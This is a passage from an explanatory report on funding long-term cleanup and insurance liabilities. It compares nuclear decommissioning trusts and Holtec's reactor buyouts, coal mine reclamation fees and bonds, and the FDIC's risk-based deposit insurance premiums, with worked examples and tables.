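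Owners report on their trusts every two years, or every year once a reactor is within five years of closing or has closed. If a report shows a shortfall, the owner must correct it before the next report is due, by adding money, providing a parent company's guarantee or waiting for the investments to grow.

The NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report* lists the decommissioning fund balance for every operating reactor. By the end of 2024, 70 of the 94 reactors already had at least as much set aside as the formula or the owner's own estimate required, although many had decades left to run.

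### Forty years of saving

Suppose a reactor will run for 40 years and cost $1 billion in today's money to dismantle. If the trust earns 2 percent a year above inflation, the owner must deposit $1 billion × 0.02 ÷ (1.02<sup>40</sup> − 1), or about $16.6 million, at the end of each year. The deposits add up to $662 million, and investment earnings supply the other $338 million.

The plan can fail if the reactor closes early or the investments do badly:

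| Yearly return above inflation | Trust after 20 years | Trust after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $331 million | $662 million |
| 1% | $365 million | $809 million |
| 2% | $402 million | $1,000 million |
| 4% | $493 million | $1,573 million |

If the reactor closes after 20 years, the trust holds about $402 million, which is $598 million short of the $1 billion needed, even though the investments performed as planned. The owner has lost the revenue that would have paid for the remaining deposits. It can find the money elsewhere or lock up the plant and wait for the fund to grow. At 2 percent a year, that takes about 46 years, and NRC rules allow up to 60 years to finish decommissioning. Early closure can therefore leave a community with an idle reactor for decades, even if the owner never defaults.

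A young plant could fall far short if it closed early. The decommissioning trust for Vogtle 4 in Georgia, the newest American reactor, held $24 million against a minimum of $549 million. The risk is smaller for most of the fleet, because older reactors have had time to save and many have permission to run well beyond 40 years.

The assumed return matters just as much. An owner that expected 4 percent would deposit only $10.5 million a year. If the trust then earned 2 percent, it would hold about $636 million after 40 years. The NRC therefore lets owners assume a return of no more than 2 percent above inflation, unless the authority that sets their electricity prices has approved a higher figure.

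This limit is fairly cautious, but owners can also count growth after a reactor closes. Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania should have about $415 million when its licence expires in 2036, against an estimated cost of $921 million. At 2 percent annual growth, an untouched trust would need about 40 years to close that gap. The NRC's finding of no shortfalls therefore means that owners can probably pay eventually, but they may not all be able to start work as soon as their reactors close.

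The trusts for operating reactors grew from about $67 billion at the end of 2022 to $84 billion two years later. Most of the increase probably came from investment gains, since Vogtle 4 was the only reactor added to the total in that time. A few bad years in the markets could reverse those gains.

### Selling a closed plant

Some owners who do not want to wait or manage the work themselves use a liability buyout, in which they transfer a closed plant, its licence and its trust to a company that specialises in dismantling. The buyer takes on the cleanup and keeps any trust money it does not spend. The biggest buyer is Holtec, a New Jersey company that also makes storage casks for spent fuel. Its main rival is NorthStar.

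Sellers say that buyouts get plants dismantled sooner. When the NRC approved Entergy's sale of the Indian Point plant, north of New York City, the company's chief executive said the buyer would clear the site "decades sooner than otherwise thought possible", according to Real Estate In-Depth's *NRC Approves License Transfer of Indian Point Energy Center*. A specialist can move equipment and experienced crews from one plant to the next, and finishing early saves years of paying for guards and maintenance.

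The NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report* for closed reactors gives the position at four plants sold in this way, at the end of 2024:

| Plant | Buyer | Trust balance | Remaining radiological cost | Expected finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Point (three reactors) | Holtec | $1,661 million | $1,258 million | 2033 |
| Pilgrim, Massachusetts | Holtec | $485 million | $212 million | 2031 |
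| Oyster Creek, New Jersey | Holtec | $362 million | $162 million | 2029 |
| Vermont Yankee | NorthStar | $114 million | $72 million | 2030 |

These margins are less comfortable than they look because the NRC has let Holtec also use the trusts at Pilgrim and Oyster Creek to store spent fuel and restore the sites. At Pilgrim, fuel storage was expected to cost another $330 million and restoration $15 million, according to Holtec's *Pilgrim NDCAP Update* (2025). That brought the total to $557 million, $72 million more than the trust held. Holtec was counting on investment growth to cover the difference.

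### Oyster Creek

Oyster Creek is the more advanced of Holtec's large projects. Exelon closed the reactor in 2018, more than ten years before its licence expired, and sold it to Holtec the next year. By the end of 2025 Holtec had spent $777 million there, according to Holtec Decommissioning International's *Report on Status of Decommissioning Funding for Reactors* (2026). About $471 million went on radiological work and $281 million on spent fuel. The trust still held $336 million, but owed Holtec $44 million of that for work already done. Holtec expected to spend another $237 million and have $81 million left in 2035.

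The radiological work should cost about $607 million in total, without adjusting earlier spending for inflation. The NRC's minimum for Nine Mile Point 1, a reactor of similar age, size and design in New York, is $641 million. The formula therefore seems about right for the work it covers. But the whole project will cost just over $1 billion, so a trust holding only the minimum would have fallen far short.

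Holtec's projected surplus is less secure than it looks, because the total cost of radiological work seems to have risen by about $36 million in 2025, although Holtec reported no significant increase. The company spent $76 million that year instead of the planned $53 million, which it attributed to doing some work earlier. If that fully explained the extra spending, the remaining cost should have fallen by as much as Holtec spent. The estimate for the remaining radiological work was $162 million at the end of 2024. Holtec spent $65 million on it in 2025, which should have left about $100 million after inflation, but the new estimate is $136 million.

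The projection also has fuel storage costs ending in 2035, presumably because Holtec expects the spent fuel to be gone by then, but the federal government still has nowhere to put it. At the projected $7.5 million a year, the surplus would pay for about 12 more years of storage, though Holtec may be able to recover such costs by suing the government.

The NRC has approved Holtec's plan for the last phase of the cleanup, and the company wants to build four small reactors on the site, according to POWER's *Holtec Targets 2036 for 1.36-GW SMR-300 Project at Oyster Creek*. A buyer can therefore profit from the land as well as the decommissioning trust.

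### Indian Point

New York State fought the Indian Point sale. In 2021 it went to court over the NRC's decisions to approve the transfer and to relax the limits on how Holtec could use the trusts (State of New York, petition in *New York v. NRC*). Holtec later took over the plant under an agreement that Westchester County also signed.

The debate has since shifted to who is financially responsible for the cleanup. Separate Holtec subsidiaries own the reactors and their trusts (Federal Register, 2020). In May 2026 Holtec asked the NRC to let it transfer control of these and its other plant-owning subsidiaries to an independent manager (Doell, 2026, *Holtec Decommissioning International*). Holtec also needs approval from New York's utility regulator to place the Indian Point companies under a new affiliate.

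Riverkeeper, an environmental group, objects that Holtec has not shown that the affiliate has assets of its own to cover a shortfall. The county executive wants the regulator to reject the plan unless Holtec provides enforceable guarantees. Holtec replied that the NRC had approved the change, that its obligations would stay the same and that the independent manager would improve oversight of the money, according to News 12 Westchester's *Officials, advocates question Holtec's Indian Point restructuring plan* (2026). The mayor of Buchanan, the village where the plant stands, said she understood that the trusts were sufficient.

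### Who pays if a trust runs out?

The argument for buyouts is that the buyer has an incentive to work quickly and cheaply. The buyer cannot save money by leaving too much radioactive material behind, because the NRC will not end the licence until the site meets the NRC's limits. But the incentive to save money is weaker when the buyer's sister companies do the work. Extra revenue from Indian Point helped make 2024 unusually profitable for Holtec, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Holtec can evidently earn money while it spends the trust, without waiting for whatever is left over.

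Critics fear that buyers have underestimated the costs. Fortune reported that state attorneys general and nuclear experts had warned that Holtec and NorthStar could drain the trusts and go bankrupt. A subsidiary whose main asset is the trust is clearly judgment-proof. It keeps the savings if the work goes well but has little else to lose if costs run far over.

Before a reactor is sold, the utility that owns it can often charge customers more to cover a shortfall. Peach Bottom 1 in Pennsylvania, for example, had $179 million set aside for a remaining cost of $259 million, and its owner can cover the gap through electricity bills. The owner of Fermi 1 in Michigan has guaranteed $35 million because its trust is $24 million short. For Oyster Creek and Pilgrim, Holtec's funding report lists no financial assurance beyond the trusts. Holtec's purchases end customers' liability, which the company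 presents as a benefit, but this also removes the party most able to pay for an overrun.

CAI's *Parts of Pilgrim nuclear reactor to be moved to vaults* (2026) reported that when a member of the state's advisory panel on Pilgrim asked what the restructuring would mean for Massachusetts, a Holtec official promised to finish the job "with the funds that are available". That promise does not commit Holtec to adding money. Holtec also has not raised the new capital it was seeking. It postponed its stock market launch in September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Holtec postpones planned stock market launch* (2026).

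None of the four trusts in the table has run out of money. The warnings may still prove right, because the buyers have years of work left.

### What the auditors found

In 2023 and 2024 NRC inspectors found that Holtec had spent trust money on unrelated activities at four plants: $84,000 at Pilgrim, $63,000 at Indian Point, $62,000 at Oyster Creek and $57,000 at Palisades in Michigan. The total of $266,000 is tiny compared with the trusts, but the NRC's inspector general hired the accounting firm Crowe to examine how the agency oversees the trust money.

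In the resulting review, Nuehring (2025) judged oversight adequate but found that NRC staff mainly check whether a trust has enough money, not how the owner spends it. Owners of closed plants usually do not have to give notice before withdrawing money. The inspectors who found the four violations had no financial training, and the agency rarely used its programme of spot checks.

Crowe also compared yearly spending with estimates in 62 reports from 2020 to 2024 and found that spending exceeded the estimate in 49. Owners gave reasonable explanations in 38 of those cases, such as a change in the timing of work, and none in the other 11. In seven of those 11, the excess was at least 25 percent, the level at which NRC staff usually investigate. Higher spending in one year does not prove that a project will cost more overall, but if timing were the only cause, more reports would probably show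 spending below the estimate.

Restarting a closed reactor creates another gap. Holtec kept withdrawing money from the Palisades trust after it decided to reopen the plant. It told the NRC that the withdrawals repaid it for earlier dismantling work, and supplied details. Crowe found no rule requiring owners to provide such details. The owners of two other closed plants also plan to restart them.

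### Why the trusts have held up

The decommissioning trusts have avoided the main failure of the Nuclear Waste Fund because each plant has its own trust, which the owner can use without a vote in Congress. One owner's bankruptcy would not empty another plant's trust. But coal companies also post bonds for individual mines, and those bonds have fallen short, so separate accounts cannot be the whole explanation.

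It also helps that every reactor eventually closes, whereas an owner may never have an accident. Regulators could build the cost of dismantling into electricity prices from the start. Because owners know they will have to dismantle their plants, they have some reason to keep them clean. The NRC claimed that its funding rules create a "great incentive to minimize contamination", in a passage repeated in the Federal Register's *Decommissioning Planning* (2011). But the formula depends on a reactor's type and size, not on how contaminated it is, so an owner benefits only later, when a cleaner plant costs less to dismantle.

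Finally, the cost of dismantling a reactor can be estimated. The required amounts for operating reactors run from about $416 million to $1.4 billion, a far narrower range than the government's projections for the waste fund. Companies have dismantled enough reactors to know roughly what the work involves, and regular reports let owners correct mistakes while they still have income. Estimates may be less reliable for new designs, for which the NRC has proposed more tailored funding rules.

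## Why do coal fees and cleanup bonds fall short?

American coal companies, like reactor owners, must show in advance that someone can pay to clean up their sites. Reactor owners mostly save the money in trusts, but most coal cleanup depends on a company's promise to pay later. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 set a fee on each ton of coal mined, which pays to repair mines abandoned before the law, and required each operator to post a reclamation bond for its own mine. The fee and the bonds both work best when the coal industry is healthy, but US coal output fell by about 30 percent between 2016 and 2024.

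### The fee on today's coal

Before 1977 no federal law made coal companies restore the land, and many left behind open shafts, bare cliffs and acidic water. To fund the cleanup, Congress charged the companies still mining, much as it later taxed chemical makers to clean up old dumps. The original fee was 35 cents a ton for surface-mined coal, according to the Federal Register (2022). By 2012 it was 28 cents, and 12 cents for coal from underground mines, according to the *Notice of Reauthorization of Fee Collection Authority* (2021) from the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE), the federal agency that collects the fee.

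The 2021 infrastructure law extended the fee to September 2034 but cut the rates by a fifth, so surface mines now pay 22.4 cents a ton, or 10 percent of the coal's value if that is less. Consumer prices have risen roughly fivefold since 1977, so the current rate is worth about an eighth of the original after inflation.

By September 2022, the fee and the interest on it had brought in $12.0 billion, according to OSMRE's *Reclaiming Abandoned Mine Lands*. Only $6.3 billion had gone to states and tribes as cleanup grants. Another $1.9 billion had paid for the agency's running costs and emergencies, and $1.6 billion had gone to miners' health and retirement plans. Congress had not yet released the remaining $2.2 billion.

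The remaining cleanup would cost almost as much as the fund had collected in total. Using estimates from states and tribes, the Congressional Research Service (2022) reported about $11.5 billion in unfunded cleanup costs at eligible sites. The figure was at least $10.2 billion in 2017, so the known backlog grew even while the fee was paying for repairs.

A fee per ton raises less when companies mine less, but the old mines cost just as much to repair. This table shows the most the fee could have raised if every ton had come from a surface mine:

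| | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal mined | 730 million tons | 512 million tons |
| Surface-mining rate | 28 cents | 22.4 cents |
| Most the fee could raise | $204 million | $115 million |

About two-thirds of the drop comes from lower output and the rest from the rate cut. Even at $115 million a year, the fee would take a century to raise $11.5 billion. Coal output looks unlikely to recover enough to change this. The industry has been shrinking for almost two decades, and new federal lease sales in Montana and Wyoming drew very low bids in late 2025, according to KUNC's *There are 360 billion tons of coal under federal land* (2026).

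Congress therefore turned to general revenue for the $11.3 billion that the 2021 law added for old mines, as Marshall (2021) reported in *Congress nears historic coal mine cleanup investment* before the bill passed. OSMRE's *Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act* describes the funding as $725 million a year through 2037. That is at least six times what the fee can now raise. To raise that much from the fee instead, Congress would have needed an average rate of about $1.42 a ton on 2024's output.

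The fee has never closely matched the damage. Western mines produced 53 percent of American coal in 2024, and the big mines of Wyoming and Montana are mostly surface mines, which pay the higher rate. The new grants are based on historic production, and the largest for fiscal year 2026, $229 million, went to Pennsylvania, according to the trade publication Mining Connection.

### What a bond covers

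The abandoned mine fund cannot be used to clean up mines that opened under the 1977 law, as Savage (2022), of the environmental group Appalachian Voices, told a House committee. The operators of those mines are supposed to have covered cleanup costs with bonds.

Before mining starts, the operator submits a plan for restoring the land, usually by regrading it to roughly its original shape and replanting it. The regulator, in most cases a state agency, estimates what the plan would cost if someone else had to carry it out. A full-cost bond covers the whole estimate. The operator must later show that the new vegetation has survived for five years, or ten in dry areas, so the bond may have to stay in place long after mining ends.

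Some states also allow pool bonds. The operator posts a smaller bond, often a set amount per acre, and pays a fee on each ton of coal into a shared fund. If any member fails, the fund covers the rest of the cleanup cost. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) found such systems in six states, including West Virginia and Kentucky.

The value of a bond also depends on who stands behind it. GAO added up the bonds that regulators held in 2017:

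| Type | What the regulator holds | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | A guarantee from a surety company, which charges the operator for it | $7.8 billion |
| Collateral bond | Cash, securities, bank letters of credit or claims on property | $1.2 billion |
| Self-bond | The operator's own promise to pay | $1.2 billion |

Mining companies like self-bonds because they cost nothing (Climate Home News, *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine ‘self-bonds’*). But self-bonds add almost no protection, since the law already makes the operator responsible for the cleanup. They do not help with the judgment-proof problem, because a company that cannot afford the cleanup cannot honour its promise to pay for it.

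### A bond that was too small

One Utah operator that had posted a $445,000 bond stopped mining in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013. The state recalculated the cost of cleanup in 2014 and concluded that it needed about $195,000 more, which the operator never provided. The state collected the original bond in 2017.

If the new estimate of $640,000 was right, the state was 30 percent short. The result would have been very different under other types of bond:

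| Bond | What the bond or bankruptcy claim yields | What remains to be paid |
|---|---|---|
| Full-cost surety bond, solvent surety company | $640,000 | $0 |
| The bond Utah actually held | $445,000 | $195,000 |
| Pool bond for 10 percent of the cost | $64,000 | $576,000, from the pool |
| Self-bond, 15 percent recovered in bankruptcy | $96,000 | $544,000 |

A Utah official told GAO that the state expected $445,000 to be enough, so the 2014 estimate may have been too high. But the regulator asked for more money at a bad time, when the operator was already bankrupt and had earned nothing from the mine for two years. Even before bankruptcy, demanding a bigger bond from a struggling company may push it out of business and leave the regulator with the cleanup.

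A mine's first bond includes nothing for long-term water treatment, because the law bars regulators from approving a mine they expect to pollute water over the long term. If acidic water appears later, the state must ask for more money, perhaps when the mine is nearly exhausted. Surety companies prefer obligations with a clear end date, and water treatment may have none. Pennsylvania lets operators set up trust funds for treatment instead.

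States and OSMRE told GAO that operators had forfeited more than 450 bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. The money was enough to pay for cleanup in 52 percent of cases and too little in 22 percent, and officials did not yet know whether it would be enough in the rest. These percentages leave out pool bonds, which were never meant to cover the full cost, and don't show how large the shortfalls were.

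### The bankruptcies of 2015 and 2016

Three of the country's largest coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with about $2 billion in self-bonds between them. OSMRE had written its self-bonding rules in 1983, when it thought some coal companies were so sound that bankruptcy was unlikely.

As a safeguard, the rules limited a company's self-bonds to 25 percent of its tangible net worth in the United States, so a $411 million self-bond required a net worth of more than $1.6 billion. But much of a coal company's worth is in its mines, and their value falls with demand for coal. State regulators also relied on past accounts and might not know how much the company had self-bonded elsewhere. A subsidiary could qualify without reporting on its parent's finances, even though the parent might later drain the subsidiary's assets.

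In 2015 Wyoming decided that one coal operator no longer qualified to self-bond and ordered it to replace its $411 million self-bond. The operator entered bankruptcy without replacing it. The law required the operator to find another bond or stop mining, but closing the mines would have cut off the income that might pay for their cleanup. Wyoming let it keep mining without a valid bond. In return, the state received a $61 million claim, about 15 percent of the self-bond, that would rank ahead of other creditors if the company was liquidated.

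The gamble worked, and the operator replaced the bond about 17 months after the order. By October 2017 all three companies had reorganised and either replaced their self-bonds or were expected to. Taxpayers escaped the $2 billion loss many had feared, but only because the companies survived. If they had been liquidated, Wyoming might have had to recover most of its $411 million as an ordinary creditor.

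### Mines that change hands

A company can also survive by getting rid of its worst mines. In 2017 Alpha Natural Resources, once the third-largest American coal producer, paid the little-known Lexington Coal hundreds of millions of dollars to take over mines, according to *West Virginians Could Get Stuck Cleaning Up the Coal Industry’s Messes*, an investigation by ProPublica and Mountain State Spotlight. Alpha presumably expected the mines to cost more than they would earn.

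Lexington grew by acquiring permits from bankrupt companies, and ProPublica listed it among the firms whose failure could overwhelm West Virginia's cleanup fund. Such transfers, like the sales of closed reactors to Holtec, leave the cleanup to a company with less to lose. They also become harder to arrange as the industry shrinks, because fewer solvent companies remain to take over failed companies' mines.

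### The pools in West Virginia and Kentucky

Coal operators' bonds in West Virginia have historically covered 10 percent of the actual cost of cleanup, and state funds have had to cover the rest, according to West Virginia University's *West Virginia's Mine Land Reclamation System* (2024). A tax on coal mining supports those funds, so they shrink as the industry shrinks.

By late 2023 the state's land reclamation fund had fallen to $15 million, its lowest level in more than 20 years. If a mine costs $10 million to restore and its bond pays $1 million, the fund must cover the other $9 million, so it had enough for one such mine but not two. A separate fund for treating polluted water was on course to lose half its balance in ten years.

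ProPublica found that auditors had repeatedly questioned the programme's funding over 40 years, but legislators neither required adequate bonds nor raised the coal tax enough to replace them. In 2021, legislative leaders asked the federal government for $8 billion instead of adopting their own auditors' recommendations for strengthening the fund.

A federal review in 2010 found that Kentucky's bonds did not always cover the cost of cleanup, partly because the state's estimates left out basic expenses such as moving equipment to the site. Kentucky proposed a better method, but in May 2012 OSMRE found that it would still raise too little and began the process of taking over the bonding part of the state's programme. Kentucky then increased its minimum bonds and required a review of the amounts every two years. The threat of losing control evidently had some effect, but in 2021 bonds in Kentucky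 and West Virginia together still covered less than half of an estimated $4.1 billion to $5.8 billion in cleanup costs, according to TribLive's *Appalachian states face billions in mining cleanup*.

### When the whole industry declines

A pool works well when failures are rare and unconnected. Suppose 100 mines would each cost $10 million to restore, and each has a $1 million bond. The pool then owes $9 million whenever an operator fails. If two fail in a typical year, a fee that raises $18 million a year is enough.

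Now suppose that demand for coal collapses. Output halves, so the fee raises only $9 million, and ten operators fail, so the pool owes $90 million. To cover that amount the same year, the state would have to charge the surviving operators ten times as much per ton, when they can least afford it. This could bankrupt more of them and add to the pool's cleanup costs. Idle mines that operators keep open on paper make the shortfall slightly worse, because they bring in no fees but can still leave the pool with a cleanup.

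The same decline also threatens the other kinds of bond, to different degrees. A self-bond is the most exposed, since it is worth the least when the regulator needs it. A surety company has other customers and its own capital, but it may struggle if many mines fail together. IEEFA, an energy research group critical of coal, doubts in *Taxpayer exposure to US coal reclamation costs runs deep* that surety companies could pay in a sharper downturn. By contrast, GAO rated the risk from surety bonds as low to moderate in other kinds of cleanup, though it did find failures. After one surety company failed, Alabama had collected only $127,000 of $760,000 in bonds by May 2017.

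The National Mining Association has used this worry to defend self-bonds, arguing that banning them would put a greater burden on surety companies. It would, but the burden already exists, and self-bonds leave it with the state. If surety companies refused to cover a mine at an affordable price, that would be useful evidence that its cleanup was a bad risk.

Cash or government securities would hold their value through a coal slump, and the reactor trusts follow the same principle. Texas held about $1 billion in collateral bonds in 2017, four-fifths of the national total, although collateral can also include claims on land. But collateral ties up money that a mining company would rather use elsewhere, so the state has to demand it while coal is still profitable.

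### How large is the gap?

Appalachian Voices' *Repairing the Damage* (2021), the most widely cited estimate, found that 633,000 acres in seven eastern states needed cleanup, at a cost of $7.5 billion to $9.8 billion. The states had $3.8 billion in bonds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Modern Coal Mines’ Cleanup Has Big Unbudgeted Costs, Group Says* (2021).

| Area | Bonds and funds held | Estimated cleanup cost | Share covered |
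|---|---|---|---|
| Seven eastern states, 2021 | $3.8 billion | $7.5–9.8 billion | 39–51% |
| West Virginia, 2024 | $1.1 billion | $2.3–3.6 billion | 31–48% |

The West Virginia figures come from West Virginia University, which drew some of its bond data from Appalachian Voices, so they are not a fully independent check.

The first estimate works out at about $11,800 to $15,500 an acre, compared with $6,000 an acre in bonds. The size of the shortfall therefore depends on how much of the land needs work and how much work it needs. Appalachian Voices (2024) later counted more than a million acres nationwide, but that total includes all disturbed land under active coal permits, even where it needs only partial restoration. Subtracting bonds from total costs also gives the loss if every operator walked away. That is a worst case, because solvent companies will clean up many of these mines themselves.

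The federal government can't settle the question because it doesn't measure this liability. In *Coal Mine Reclamation*, its second audit under that title, released in November 2026, GAO counted more than 5,000 coal permits and found that most had produced no coal since 2000. About 35 percent of all permits were for sites being reclaimed, but operators had left hundreds of other idle sites unrestored. OSMRE does not track how long operators take to finish reclamation, and it has not published its required annual report since 2020.

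Delaying cleanup lets the operator postpone an expense and the state avoid finding out whether the bond is large enough. GAO's *Shuttered Coal Mines Pose Severe Risks to Health and Safety* warns that the longer a site sits idle, the more likely the operator is to go bankrupt before restoring it. Appalachia has 91 percent of the permits but produces only 31 percent of the coal, so the region with the most sites to restore has relatively little new production to fund the work. Ward (2026), in *Hundreds of nonoperating Appalachian coal mines sit uncleaned*, reported that regulators had neither forced the operators of idle sites to act nor proposed a systematic remedy.

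### The rules since 2016

After the big bankruptcies, OSMRE advised states in August 2016 to stop accepting new self-bonds and soon announced that it would consider changing its bonding rules. The first Trump administration withdrew the advice and in October 2017 said it was reconsidering whether to change the rules. GAO then asked Congress to ban self-bonds, noting that among the energy and mining industries it had reviewed, federal rules allowed them only for coal. By February 2026, according to GAO, Congress had not banned them, and no pending bill would do so.

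Some states acted on their own. Virginia stopped accepting self-bonds, but some older mines there still have them. Virginia Conservation Network's *Reclaiming Coal Mines* says fees for the state's bond pool have not kept up with inflation. The group wants full-cost bonds for all new mines. It concedes that these bonds would not cover existing mines, whose operators would have to pay higher pool fees.

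Federal oversight of the states has meanwhile weakened. When OSMRE suspects a violation, it can send the state a notice to act or explain itself within ten days. A 2024 rule let citizens complain directly to OSMRE and let the agency send notices about flaws in a state's whole programme, which could have included bonds that were systematically too low. A rule that took effect in March 2026 reversed most of these changes, as National Law Review's *OSM Finalizes Oversight Rules to Closely Resemble 2020 Version* (2026) explains. Its supporters say the 2024 rule created paperwork without clearly improving enforcement.

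OSMRE can still step in when a state fails to enforce its programme, as it did in Kentucky, but the agency's staff fell from 408 in 2024 to 265 in May 2026. GAO found that the Interior Department made the cuts without first working out which skills OSMRE needed to keep.

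## Can a levy be priced to each firm's risk? The record of bank levies

American banks pay premiums for deposit insurance that rise with each bank's estimated risk, whereas coal companies pay a fee per ton that does not depend on how well they restore their land. The estimates have been good predictors of which banks are most likely to fail. But the premiums have varied much less than the risks, and for about ten years Congress barred the insurer from charging most banks.

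The insurer is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency. If a bank fails, the FDIC repays each depositor at that bank up to a limit, which is now at least $250,000. This gives people less reason to withdraw their money in a panic. It also creates moral hazard, because insured depositors don't need to care what the bank does with their money, so a reckless bank can borrow from them about as cheaply as a careful one.

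### From one rate to nine groups

The FDIC began insuring deposits in 1934 and charged every bank about 8.3 cents a year per $100 of deposits. After its fund passed $1 billion in 1950, it gave banks rebates. The failures of banks and savings and loan associations in the 1980s ended the rebates, and the rate rose from 12 cents per $100 in 1990 to 23 cents in 1993, according to the FDIC.

In 1991 Congress ordered the agency to charge by risk. Garnett, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC*, describe the system it introduced in 1993. The FDIC sorted banks into nine groups according to their capital, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses first, and the ratings that supervisors gave them, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst. Later the staff checked how often banks in each group had failed, going back to 1985 and working out which group each bank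 would have been in. Four of the nine groups show the pattern:

| Capital and supervisors' rating | Failed within five years | Premium, 1993–95 | Premium, late 1996–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised, rated 1 or 2 | 0.77% | 23 basis points | 0 |
| Well capitalised, rated 3 | 2.67% | 26 basis points | 3 basis points |
| Adequately capitalised, rated 3 | 5.51% | 29 basis points | 10 basis points |
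| Less than adequately capitalised, rated 4 or 5 | 28.84% | 31 basis points | 27 basis points |

The weakest banks failed about 37 times as often as the strongest but at first paid premiums only 35 percent higher. If each failure cost the fund 10 percent of the bank's deposits, a fair premium would have been about 1.5 basis points for the strongest group and about 60 for the weakest. On that assumption, the fund heavily overcharged the strongest banks and charged the weakest half the fair premium.

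FDIC officials knew the range of premiums was too narrow, but they had to refill the fund, and most of the money had to come from the safest group because most banks were in it. They also worried that charging weak banks the full price would help cause them to fail. Any insurer that sets premiums by risk faces this problem, because by the time it can see that a firm is in serious danger, the firm may be unable to pay a premium that matches its risk.

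### Ten years of free insurance

The main bank fund reached its legal target of 1.25 percent of insured deposits in 1995. A law passed the next year barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalised, highly rated banks as long as the fund stayed at or above the target. More than 95 percent of banks then paid nothing for insurance until the end of 2006, apart from a separate flat charge to cover interest on bonds issued earlier to rescue savings and loans.

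Banks could also open or grow without contributing. By 2005, more than 1,100 new banks had collected $262 billion in deposits and never paid a premium. Older banks had filled the fund and were in effect insuring their new competitors for free, even though FDIC researchers found that new banks failed more often.

The law treated premiums only as a way to fill the fund. Once the fund was full, it needed no more revenue, even though a bank's next risky loan was as dangerous as before. In a 2000 paper on reform, the FDIC complained that most banks paid nothing when they were doing well and high premiums when the industry was weak.

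Congress lifted the ban in 2006 and gave established banks about $4.7 billion in credits for what they had paid earlier. In 2007, banks in the safest category paid only 5 to 7 basis points. The financial crisis then drained the fund, and in 2009, while the crisis was still under way, the FDIC more than doubled their rates to 12 to 16 basis points.

The new categories ranked banks well during the crisis. Within the safest category, 0.51 percent of banks in the lowest-risk quarter failed within five years, compared with 4.57 percent in the highest-risk quarter. In the weakest category, 60.6 percent failed. These figures show that the FDIC could tell risky banks from safe ones, but not that the premiums led any bank to take fewer risks. Premiums within the safest category differed by 2 basis points, which was probably too little to change many banks' behavior.

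### Today's formula

A bank's yearly deposit insurance premium is its rate multiplied by a base, which is its average total assets minus its average tangible equity (Congressional Research Service, *Deposit Insurance and the Failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*, 2023). Tangible equity is roughly the owners' own money, so the base is roughly everything the bank owes. Until 2011 the base was only domestic deposits, which favoured large banks because they borrowed more from other sources. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets held 80 percent of the industry's assets but paid only 70 percent of the premiums, and their share rose to about 80 percent after the change.

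The FDIC uses financial ratios and supervisors' ratings to estimate a small bank's chance of failing within three years. For banks with at least $10 billion in assets, it uses a scorecard with two parts. The first rates the bank's performance and its ability to survive a bad period, using measures such as the share of higher-risk assets and how easily the bank could raise cash. The second estimates how much the fund would lose if the bank failed. The FDIC combines the two scores into a total, which its staff can adjust within limits, and uses that total to set the bank's rate. The purpose is to charge banks for risks when they take them, before loans go bad.

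The FDIC's rates before adjustments had ranged from 3 to 30 basis points since 2016. FDIC (2022) proposed raising every rate by 2 basis points from January 2023. According to the Kansas City Fed, the range for established small banks is now 5 to 32 basis points.

Consider two large banks that each have $110 billion in assets and $10 billion in tangible equity. Both have a base of $100 billion, but the scorecard gives one a rate of 5 basis points and the other a rate of 20:

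| Bank | Base | Rate | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bank | $100 billion | 5 basis points | $50 million |
| Riskier bank | $100 billion | 20 basis points | $200 million |
| Riskier bank, after replacing $1 billion of debt with equity | $99 billion | 20 basis points | $198 million |
| Riskier bank, after improving its score | $100 billion | 15 basis points | $150 million |

The riskier bank gains little from a smaller base and much more from a better score. (The third row leaves out any improvement in score that extra equity might bring.) But even the $150 million gap between the two banks' premiums may be a weak deterrent, because the riskier bank could cover it by earning an extra 0.14 percentage points a year on its assets.

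The insurance fund held $150.1 billion in September 2025, or 1.40 percent of insured deposits, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). This reserve ratio had risen to 1.48 percent by the second quarter of 2026, according to an FDIC release that Compliance Alliance republished. The FDIC's *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026* gives the current legal minimum as 1.35 percent and the agency's long-term target as 2 percent. At September 2025 deposit levels, meeting the 2 percent target would have required about $214 billion.

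The FDIC nevertheless proposed in June 2026 to cut premiums by 2 basis points for small banks and 1 for large ones. ABA Banking Journal reported that large banks could save up to one more basis point by preparing information that would help the FDIC manage and sell them after a failure. The agency put the total reduction at $4 billion. The proposal would also raise the size at which a bank counts as large, and comments were due by 31 August, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes assessment and resolution submission changes for insured depository institutions* (2026). The proposal is much milder than the 1996 law, because every bank would still pay and riskier banks would still pay more. But it would again lower premiums in good times, while the fund is still short of the agency's own target.

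### The 2023 failures

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Many had far more in their accounts than the insurance limit. On 12 March the Treasury secretary invoked an exception for threats to the whole financial system, which allowed the FDIC to protect deposits above the limit. A year later the FDIC estimated the total loss on the two banks at $22.5 billion, of which $19.2 billion came from protecting uninsured depositors.

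Premiums depend partly on confidential ratings, so outsiders cannot fully reconstruct how the FDIC scored Silicon Valley Bank. But the published rates show the most it could have paid. The highest total rate for a large bank in 2022 was about 40 basis points. At that rate, two banks with a combined base of $300 billion would have paid $1.2 billion a year, or about 5% of the loss.

An insurer does not need each bank to prepay the cost of its own failure, so with these figures 40 basis points would be a fair price for a bank with a 5 percent chance of failing each year. The larger problem is that about 85 percent of the loss came from a promise the government made only after the banks had failed. An insurer that prices the risk of repaying insured depositors will charge too little if the government then decides to rescue everyone.

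The law requires banks to repay any loss from using this exception, so the FDIC imposed a special assessment, in effect a retrospective premium. It based each bank's share on the uninsured deposits it had reported for the end of 2022, excluding the first $5 billion. A banking group with $7.5 billion in uninsured deposits paid 3.36 basis points on $2.5 billion, or $840,000, each quarter. The charge was due to run for eight quarters.

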